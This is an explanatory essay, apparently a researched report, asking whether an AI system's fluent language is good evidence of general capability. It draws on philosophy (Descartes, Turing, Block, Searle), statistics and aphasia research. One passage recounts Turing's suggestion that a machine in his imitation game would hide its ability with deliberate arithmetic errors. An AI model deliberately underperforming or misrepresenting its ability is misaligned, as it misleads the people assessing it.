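# Is linguistic competence good evidence of general capability in AI?

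## The inference from fluent language to general ability

Linguistic competence is the ability to produce and understand a language. In people, it comes with many other skills and much knowledge. Someone who can explain a bus timetable almost certainly knows what a bus is, can count, and can guess what the listener wants to know. People therefore treat fluent speech as a sign of a capable mind, and they are usually right. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce fluent text. It is less clear how strongly an AI system's fluency is evidence of general capability, meaning the ability to perform well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

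The mathematician Alan Turing based a test on this inference in 1950, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises an article in the journal *Science* on the test's legacy. The article argues that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that the test's focus on human-likeness still influences discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Some people now say AGI has arrived.

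The answer matters in practice because laws and company policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which new safeguards, reporting duties or a pause apply. Nobody can observe general capability directly, so a threshold has to rely on an indicator that is easier to observe. An indicator that overstates capability causes false alarms, which lead companies to restrict harmless products and officials to discount later warnings. One that understates it lets dangerous systems pass. Linguistic competence could understate capability too. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, an ability that a test of conversation would not detect.

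Policymakers can rarely wait for a perfect indicator. The same assessment describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. In 2025 several developers' tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, so they added safeguards that might prove unnecessary rather than risk leaving a dangerous model without them.

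### Formal and functional competence

"Good at language" can mean two things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, drew the distinction that much later work uses. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get grammar, word structure and word choice right. An English speaker says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", making the verb agree with "dogs" even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before it. The same speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not.

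Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" takes a little reasoning, and "Not all birds can fly" takes knowledge of birds. Language users also have to keep track of the situation being described. "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown" is grammatical, but the second sentence refers to a dog that the first has ruled out. A listener needs social understanding to tell whether a shout of "Water!" is a plea, a warning or an order to a waiter.

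Mahowald and colleagues found that the models of 2023 and early 2024 had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. On BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one small model trained on about as much language as a child might hear scored 86%, against a human baseline of 89%. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, could add two-digit numbers but could not reliably add three-digit ones. Some models could handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but struggled to infer that better syntax would then mean better semantics. Mahowald and colleagues called the mistake of inferring thought from fluency the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, and observed that people had already made it with Eliza, a very basic chatbot of the 1960s.

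Those results are now out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by 2025, although they still failed at some simple-looking tasks, such as counting objects in an image. This progress is consistent with the view of Mahowald and colleagues, who said explicitly that functional competence was not out of reach for language-based models. Their case for testing the two competences separately does not depend on the scores of any one generation of models.

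Critics attacked the distinction from opposite sides. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, doubted that LLMs had even formal competence. They showed ChatGPT judging grammar inconsistently, and once defending a faulty sentence by claiming that the verb "was" agreed with the subject "sounds", an explanation no human speaker would offer. Their objection concerns how a model produces sentences and how consistently it judges them. It does little to challenge the observation that the sentences are mostly well formed, which is the only evidence used by someone who infers ability from fluency.

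Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, thought the distinction useful but doubted that anyone could measure functional competence cleanly. A person who has lost language can still compose music, which shows thought without words. By contrast, researchers tested LLMs' common sense and social reasoning through written questions and answers, so a high score might reflect verbal associations between the two. This was a fair criticism of the tests of 2023. It has less force when something other than a reader checks the result, such as when running a computer program shows whether it works, regardless of how well its comments are written.

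### Needed for thought, enough for thought, evidence of thought

People arguing about language and intelligence often conflate three claims: that thought needs language, that language is enough for thought, and that language is evidence of thought. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, distinguish the first two and reject both. They reject the first because some patients can still reason after losing language, and the second because some people with intact language do not reason normally.

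Neither finding settles whether language is evidence of thought. Fever is neither necessary nor sufficient for influenza, but it is still evidence of it. Something can also be necessary without being evidence, and this case matters more for AI. Fire needs oxygen, but finding oxygen in a room is no reason to suspect a fire, because rooms without fires contain it too.

The same separation helps with the strongest recent argument in favour of language. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) propose that language may be a key ingredient of general intelligence in both people and machines. They argue that vocabularies store abstractions worked out by generations of speakers, such as exact numbers, and that a powerful learner that has to predict text well ends up modelling the world the text describes. They also reject the idea that an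 LLM's skill at, say, medical diagnosis is independent of language just because different circuits handle diagnosis and grammar. If they are right, training on language would explain why LLMs can do so many things, but an observer would still not know how well prose quality separates able systems from weak ones. Lupyan and colleagues point out that learning to follow "Good" with "morning" takes little beyond simple transition probabilities. A piece of language is stronger evidence of an ability when it would be harder to produce without that ability.

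### How much a sign is worth

Statisticians measure the strength of a sign with a likelihood ratio: how much more often the sign appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Multiplying the odds before seeing the sign by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a regulator looks at 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are highly capable and 900 are weak. The odds that a given system is capable are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If 90% of the capable systems and 5% of the weak ones show some sign, then 90 capable systems and 45 weak ones show it. The likelihood ratio is 18, so the odds that a system with the sign is capable rise to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. If instead 99% of the capable systems and 95% of the weak ones show the sign, then 99 capable systems and 855 weak ones show it, and the probability rises only from 10% to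 about 10.4%.

In the second case, the capable systems show the sign more reliably than before, but it is nearly useless as evidence of capability because the weak systems show it too. Its absence would still be informative. Only 1 capable system lacks the sign, compared with 45 weak ones, so a system without it has about a 2% chance of being capable. Garbled prose can therefore still be evidence that a chatbot is weak, even when good prose is no longer evidence that it is capable.

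Research on models during training suggests that basic fluency now resembles the second case. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo 2, an open model, through its training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model passed 80% on BLiMP's grammar tests within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, which ask what a character who has missed an event will wrongly believe. For most of that interval, OLMo 2 had good grammar but could not do the task. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) similarly reports that well-formed prose emerged between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in scores for school mathematics or common sense.

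A similar pattern appears as models get larger. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in the Pythia family of small open models, grammar scores rise early and level off, while scores for physical common sense, situation tracking and spotting absurdities lag behind. The largest model in the comparison reached 0.824 on grammar and 0.757 on the functional tests. Scores from different tests do not share a scale, so the size of that gap means little, and the early levelling-off is more useful evidence. All of these models are small or partly trained, so they are the relevant population for the false-alarm side of the ratio.

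The value of fluency as evidence of general ability has also changed over time. Mahowald and colleagues show how successive systems continued the phrase "The meaning of life is". A simple statistical model built from *Moby-Dick* produced a jumble of words. GPT-2 was grammatical but made limited sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 both wrote passages that could pass for a person's. Fluency clearly distinguishes GPT-2 from the *Moby-Dick* model but hardly distinguishes GPT-3 from GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was much more capable.

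### How a language model is made

Part of the reason is how developers build these systems. In pretraining, an LLM predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training process adjusts its internal connections according to the error. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples produces a base model that continues text plausibly. Instruction training, a form of supervised fine-tuning, then shows the model examples of requests and good responses. Next, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for the better ones. The rewards may come from human preferences or from automatic checks where these exist, as in mathematics and programming. Many recent models also learn to write out reasoning steps before they answer.

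These stages affect fluency and ability to different degrees. Pretraining directly trains a model to produce text that resembles what people write. Rewards based on preference favour answers that people like, and a rater may like a well-written answer without checking that it is correct. Rewards based on automatic checks depend on whether the answer is correct, regardless of how well it is written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used. Models already wrote well before those gains, so reading their prose would not have revealed the improvement.

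The same assessment included a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without step-by-step reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained in neat, confident English how each line fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before settling on coffee beans, the correct answer. A reader who did not know the solution would have had no reason to fault the English of the wrong answer.

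### A sign that works for people

Imitation complicates the inference further. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about how to assess consciousness in AI, contrasts an animal and a language model that both show signs of pain. The model learned this behaviour by copying, and nobody supposes that the animal did. The same difference matters for judging capability. When a person explains a proof clearly, the most likely cause is that the person understands it. A model may instead do so because its training rewarded text resembling clear explanations.

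Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses three smiling faces to illustrate the problem. A baby's smile probably reflects happiness, but the same expression on a monkey signals terror, and on a robot it is the output of a program. Mitchell also retells the case of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof and convinced an official German inquiry in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight, because the horse was reading the questioner's face. Correct answers were good evidence that schoolchildren could do arithmetic, since they could not get the answers by reading faces as Hans did.

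Psychologists have a formal version of this worry. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving an LLM a human intelligence test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. The condition they want tested first is measurement invariance. Write X for a test score, ξ for the underlying trait and g for a group. The test is invariant if, for every level y of the trait,

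F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers with the same amount of the trait should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Treat fluency as the score and general ability as the trait, and the early OLMo 2 model looks like a violation: a person who wrote that grammatically would very rarely fail to follow what a character in a simple story believes.

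None of this shows that a fluent model lacks ability, since the only dependable way to imitate someone who solves unfamiliar problems is to solve them. Testing whether a model is only imitating takes a task on which imitation alone and ability would produce different results, as Pfungst's did. Mitchell and the researcher Martha Lewis tried this with letter puzzles, such as how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on a published set of such puzzles. When Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before and the GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies. The likelihood ratio for fluency in machines has to come from counting how many able machines and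 how many weak ones are fluent, because people learned the ratio they normally use from talking to one another.

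## Philosophical arguments about language as a test of mind

### Why flexible conversation seemed to need a mind

People treated conversation as a sign of mind long before any machine could converse. The philosopher René Descartes gave reasons for this view in 1637, in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (in English at the online library IntraText). He imagined machines that looked and moved like people and proposed two tests that would show they were not human.

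The first test is flexible speech. Descartes accepted that a machine could produce words. It might ask what you want if you touch it in one place and cry out in pain if you touch it in another. But he denied that it could vary its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second test is flexible action. Descartes thought a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from knowledge.

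Descartes gave one reason why machines could not match people in either speech or action. He held that reason is a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each act. In practice, he argued, no machine could contain enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life. On this view, flexible speech is evidence of flexible action because the same faculty produces both. Descartes did not count pronouncing words as evidence of reason, since magpies and parrots can do it without showing any understanding, while people who are born deaf and cannot speak invent signs to make their thoughts known. He did not count excellence at a single task either, since a clock keeps time better than any person.

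Descartes's reason for thinking that machines cannot be general fails if one machine can do the work of many, and Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained how it can. A digital computer stores its instructions, so a programmer can change what it does without rebuilding it. With enough storage, enough speed and the right program, it can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Turing suggested that people expect machines to be narrow because every machine they have seen was designed for a limited purpose. Turing's argument about computers does not show that a machine that converses well is general, because somebody might write a program that only converses.

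Descartes's first test outlasted his argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes would probably have accepted Turing's test as a good test of his belief that no machine can think. In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

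Turing favoured conversation as a test because of its range. Typed questions hide voice and appearance but can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his examples were a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. An interrogator can also ask follow-up questions, which Turing compared to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learned it parrot-fashion. In his example, the examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would be better than "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the poet replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A memorised speech about the poem would be little help here, because each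 question depends on the previous answer.

The game is also an incomplete measure of capability. The interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations, so a player can claim strength or heroism without proving it. Because the aim is to pass for a person, an able machine must also hide some of its ability. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. In one of his examples, the player pauses for 30 seconds and then gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine might also lose because it thinks very differently from a person. Failing the game is therefore weak evidence against a machine's capability, and Turing relied only on what success would show.

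Inferring other abilities from success in Turing's game requires a further assumption, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the "quick-probe assumption" in a 1985 essay. He later reissued the essay with a postscript as Dennett (2004), *Can Machines Think?* The assumption is that anything able to win the game under unrestricted questioning could also do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Dennett compared the game to a quick test for a great city, in a passage that Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, relayed to an early AI mailing list. A city passes if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them usually has much else.

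A small town could cheat, however, by hiring musicians and a cook and borrowing a Rembrandt. The test works only if nobody builds towns to pass it. Developers train language models to converse, so the assumption is less safe for a chatbot than for a visitor from another planet. An interrogator can compensate by asking about things the builders did not anticipate, but this takes time and skill. Dennett thought the full test was so demanding that no computer was likely ever to pass it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, designers of large language models have since claimed passes, but the significance of a pass depends heavily on how long and how freely the judges could question the machine. Turing himself predicted that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time.

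### A machine that only looks up its replies

Even a long and searching conversation might not show that a machine is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any test of a fixed length with no intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

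1. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many sentences in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one party types is sensible. A very large team could in principle write them all down, perhaps using the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.
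4. Whatever the judge types during the hour, the machine has a sensible reply, so it meets the definition.
5. All it does is search a list. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence on display belongs to the people who wrote the replies.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He did not require machines to think as people do, and said that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be fully intelligent. He objected to calling a system intelligent when it only replays somebody else's answers. In his example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess, because the grandmasters chose them.

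One reply concerns where the lookup table comes from. In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, McDermott (2014) required that the table be exhaustive and that no sentient beings had acted out the replies to fill it. The table could still be made by mechanically converting a working computer model of a mind. McDermott argued that anyone who would credit the original model with mental states should also credit the table with them. On that view, a toaster is a much less natural comparison for the table.

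A second line of reply concerns the size of the list. Suppose that the judge picks from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, and that the machine stores one reply for every possible history of the conversation. It needs 1,000 replies ready for the first turn and a million for the second. In general,

replies needed at turn n = 1,000^n = 10^(3n)

By the tenth turn the machine needs 10^30 replies, and by the fortieth it needs 10^120. Block's own figures were larger. He assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test takes 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. If the conversations are stored as a branching tree with a single reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences multiply, but the total is still 10^750.

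Block accepted these numbers but denied that they mattered, because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. He added that a machine might match an ordinary person with far fewer stored conversations and some tricks like those of the Eliza chatbot, because people are inattentive, ramble and get bored.

Anyone weighing evidence about real systems does have to care whether the machine could exist. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, worked out how long a test it could survive. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possibilities, so a store of S bits can cover every conversation only up to a length of about

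n = log₂ S bits

Shieber, a computer scientist, started from an estimate that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits and raised it to 10^200 to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 664. English carries roughly one bit per character, or five per word, so a memorising machine as large as the universe could only handle conversations of up to about 130 words, which take less than a minute at a normal speaking rate.

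The result barely changes under other assumptions. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) allowed one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, and got a limit of 36.6 seconds. A universe ten times older would have room for a thousand times as much storage, which adds only ten bits of conversation, or 0.6 seconds. The machine also cannot fetch replies faster than light travels, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would cover 5.6 seconds of conversation.

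The same calculation applies to actual computers. Turing expected machines to play his game well with about 10^9 bits of storage. An exhaustive table of that size would cover 30 bits of conversation, or six words. A table the size of a language model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would cover about nine words. If such a model keeps up a varied conversation for an hour, it must be working out most of its replies from something far more compact than an exhaustive table.

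A judge still sees only a sample of what a machine would say, and a lucky sample could mislead. Suppose that a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Shieber's 2006 paper gives an upper limit on the probability that it nevertheless succeeds in more than three-quarters of k conversations chosen at random:

probability < e^(−k/16)

For 100 conversations this is about 0.2%, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. Shieber compares this to an interactive proof in computer science, in which a checker asks random questions and accepts a tiny, known chance of error. The guarantee depends on the questions being a random draw from everything a person might say, so a thousand chats about the weather would be very little evidence that a machine can discuss chemistry.

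Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, states that the calculation defeats Block's argument but does not show that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, since a different argument against sufficiency might still succeed. The likelihood ratio depends on which weak systems could pass. Ruling out exhaustive tables, which cannot exist, therefore makes a long, varied conversation better evidence of ability, though not proof.

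Machines that combine partial memory with general tricks remain possible. This part of Block's reply is the most relevant to language models, because their training text includes many common questions along with the answers. As a precaution, Van Dijk and colleagues mention rewriting published tests so that the exact items do not appear in the training data, but they consider this only a first step.

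### Symbols without meaning

Block left open whether some other kind of program could be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle went further in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), arguing that no program could understand anything merely by running. He began with programs by the AI researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

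Searle imagined himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People pass in Chinese stories and questions, and he uses a rule book in English to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols back. The rules are so good that readers outside take the answers for those of a native speaker, but Searle would still understand no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so the program cannot give it understanding either. Critics answered that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

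We can judge what the room can do without settling that dispute. Searle stipulated that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect wrong answers. His target was "strong AI", which he defined, in a passage quoted in Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987), as the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind in exactly the sense that people do. Someone could consistently reject that view and still expect computers to beat people at every task. The room's one practical weakness is speed, since a man shuffling paper would take absurdly long to produce each reply. Dennett took this seriously, because an animal or a machine that reacts too slowly is not intelligent in any useful sense. But the delay comes from working by hand, so it does not apply to electronic computers.

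In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a claim that sounds similar but does have consequences for performance. They distinguished form (the marks or sounds of a language) from meaning, which they defined as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, usually about something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

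In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict what one islander will say to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only offer vague praise. When the islander reports a bear attack and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

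Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless continuations. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

Van Dijk and colleagues replied to these arguments. They pointed out that predicting words is only the training objective, and that a model can learn a lot by getting better at it. Researchers had found that models internally represent the grammatical structure of sentences, and represent relations between concepts in ways that match human judgements, without being trained to do either. People also use language to explain things and to describe objects and processes, so a learner could recover information about the world from text. Van Dijk and colleagues agreed that children learn from sight, touch, movement and feedback, all of which a text-only model lacks, but they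 thought it unclear how to weigh those disadvantages against the much larger amount of language the model receives.

The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model. It hears two people chatting, while a model's training text includes engineering manuals and advice on surviving bears. If Bender and Koller were right, the extra text should not have helped, because they objected to the kind of data, not the amount. The arithmetic example is the clearest test of this. GPT-3, released the same year and trained only on text, could do sums of that size, so that specific prediction was wrong.

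Later successes are harder to interpret. A current chatbot answers the bear question with ordinary wildlife-safety advice, but many models have now also learned from images and from rewards for correct answers. Bender and Koller's claim was about systems trained on form alone, so these models do not strictly test it. The claim is now less useful as a guide to what AI can do, however, because developers no longer build systems that way.

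### Which arguments are about capability

Shieber (2007) compares faking a cold with faking fluency in Italian. Someone can fake a cold by coughing, because coughing is only a symptom of an infection that observers can't see. Nobody can fake fluent Italian through an hour's conversation, because speaking it fluently is all there is to being fluent. Philosophers who reject Turing's test think intelligence is like the cold, while those who accept it think intelligence is like fluency. Whichever side is right, capability is like fluency, because a system that reliably does a task can do it, whatever its method. An observer who sees a system do one task can still be wrong to assume that it can do another.

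An argument about language bears on capability if it implies something about which tasks a fluent machine will pass or fail. Descartes's argument does, because he expected every machine to fail in open conversation or unfamiliar situations. Dennett's quick-probe assumption does too, because it implies that a machine that can handle free questioning will succeed at much else. Bender and Koller's argument also bears on capability, as long as it predicts failures such as the one with "three plus five". If a defender replies that a model can give the right answer without grasping its meaning, the claim is now about understanding, and no test score could count against it.

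Searle's argument was of that second kind from the start. So was an objection by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, which Turing discussed, that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing answered that this standard, taken to its extreme, would stop anyone from knowing that other people think. These arguments may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat machines, but they give a regulator no reason to expect a fluent system to be less able or less dangerous.

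Block's argument belongs partly to each group. Its claim about the concept of intelligence implies nothing about performance, because his machine never gives a bad reply within its hour. But the argument also describes how good performance could stop abruptly, since the machine has no stored replies for a conversation that runs past the hour.

Van Dijk and colleagues would separate the groups less sharply. They take the pragmatic view that people attribute understanding to one another because it helps them predict behaviour, and that it makes sense to attribute it to a machine when it helps in the same way. Understanding would then consist largely in what a system can reliably do, so evidence about capability would also be evidence about understanding.

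The arguments that do concern capability depend largely on an assumption Descartes made without testing it. He assumed that flexible speech and flexible action come from a single faculty. If they come from different faculties, a system could speak flexibly without being able to act flexibly. Some people who have lost their language through brain damage can still play chess or do arithmetic, which is direct evidence on whether one ability can exist without the other.

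## Patients and brain scans: how language and reasoning separate

Much of the debate about language and thought has focused on aphasia, the loss of language ability through brain damage, often a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia reason well, so poor speech can hide ability. People who speak well but reason poorly are more relevant to judging a chatbot, because they show that good speech can hide a lack of ability.

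### The language network and the multiple demand network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. To find a person's language areas, researchers scan them reading sentences and reading made-up words, then subtract the made-up-word result from the sentence result. This removes activity common to both tasks, such as the response to seeing letters. It usually leaves a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, which neuroscientists call the language network.

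According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these language areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are active when people understand or produce language. They respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to invented ones, which suggests they handle both sentence structure and word meaning. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) add in *The language network as a natural kind* that the areas are strongly interconnected and that language causally depends on them.

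The multiple demand network consists of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. It is active during many kinds of task. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists tests of working memory, holding back a response and switching attention. Psychologists link this network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is probably the closest human counterpart to general capability.

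The two networks lie close together in places but respond to different tasks. Mathematics activates the multiple demand network and produces little response in the language network. Reading computer code does the same, even though code has its own vocabulary and grammar.

### Reasoning without language

Rosemary Varley, a neuroscientist at University College London, has tested people with severe aphasia for decades. In one of her studies, which Fedorenko and colleagues summarise, patients who had great difficulty with grammar did as well as healthy people on a range of number problems. Other studies by Varley's group describe a man with severe aphasia who could do algebra, and a patient who could reason about causes and other people's beliefs. Researchers in such studies first check that the patient has lost words and grammar, not just the ability to hear or move the mouth.

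This evidence did not cover formal logic. Logic seems the kind of reasoning most likely to depend on language, because logical arguments, like sentences, combine small parts into larger structures according to rules. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested whether it does. They scanned 29 healthy adults doing logic tasks, with at least 17 on each task, and gave similar tasks to two men with severe aphasia.

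The first task tested induction, which means working out a general rule from examples. Participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to guess the rule. One rule that fits this example is to copy the last number to the front. Other rules included adding two to every number and removing repeats. Participants then applied their guess to a new list and learned whether they were right. For comparison, the researchers later told them the rule and asked them only to apply it.

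The second task tested deduction, which means working out what follows from given statements. Participants read short arguments called syllogisms and judged whether the conclusion followed. An easy one has the form "If the box is heavy, it is not red. The box is heavy. So it is not red." A harder one requires reasoning from the color back to the weight, as in "If the box is heavy, it is not red. The box is red. So it is not heavy." Half of the arguments used invented words.

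The third task required both kinds of reasoning. Participants in the scanner looked at four geometric patterns and picked the odd one out. The harder sets required them to find a rule, while in the easy sets the answer was visible at a glance.

For each task, Kean and colleagues measured how much more the language network responded to the demanding version than to the comparison version.

| Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% signal change) | Statistically reliable? |
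|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than made-up words | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a rule rather than applying a known one | 0.26 | Yes |
| Harder rather than easier syllogisms | −0.04 | No |
| Harder rather than easier patterns | 0.15 | No |

The language areas did respond to induction, but about a sixth as strongly as to sentences. Even while participants were searching for a rule, these areas were no more active than when participants read made-up words.

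The language network responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms, about as strongly as to ordinary sentences, because participants had to read them. The response was no stronger for the hard ones. Kean and colleagues conclude that the language network reads the problem and another system solves it. This is plausible, but comparing easy and hard syllogisms would miss any logical work that the language network does equally for both.

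The patients provide a separate test, because their language areas were extensively damaged. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, scored at or below chance on tests of understanding sentences. They had marked trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of the 25 number rules he tried, and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed reliably from the scores of 40 healthy people of similar age.

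The men also took a standard test of choosing the missing piece of a pattern. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. Those scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, or in roughly the top 1% and top 4%. The patients could also explain the number rules without words, using gestures or sketches, according to a news article on the study from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. G.S., for example, drew a diagram of the rule that reverses a list.

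Someone who judged these men by their speech would have badly underestimated them. According to the same article, people with aphasia can still solve sudoku puzzles or manage the family's money, but others often mistake their trouble communicating for trouble thinking.

Reasoning is separable from language, but it may not be a single ability. The multiple demand network responded strongly when participants searched for number rules or compared patterns, but harder syllogisms did not engage it more than easy ones did. They engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas. Social reasoning depends on another network. If human reasoning has several parts, strong performance on one kind of reasoning problem is also an imperfect guide to performance on another.

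Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients is a small number, but argue that the cases are still valuable because someone with milder aphasia might be reasoning with whatever language remains. They also want tests of pure deduction that use no words. The patients could not attempt the written syllogisms, so the evidence that deduction survives aphasia comes from pattern puzzles, which also need induction.

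A more important limit for comparisons with AI is that all the participants were adults, and both patients had learned to count, argue and follow rules while their language was intact. The results show that a mature brain can reason without language, but not that a brain could have learned to reason without it, which Kean and colleagues say explicitly they did not test. A language model acquires its abilities largely from text, so the more relevant question is how language contributes to learning. Lupyan and colleagues propose that language supplies ready-made abstractions to a learner, and everything that S.A. and G.S. could do is compatible with this proposal.

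Deaf children whose hearing parents do not know a sign language may go for years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and understand chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. They attribute these delays to missing information, since children learn much of what they know about the world by being told. On that account, language is important for learning even if people do not think in it.

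### Evidence that losing language harms reasoning

Larger studies of stroke patients seem to contradict the case studies. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (Gainotti, 2021) reviews many in which people with aphasia did poorly on tasks that require no speech, such as sorting objects into groups, completing patterns and choosing the right colour for a drawing.

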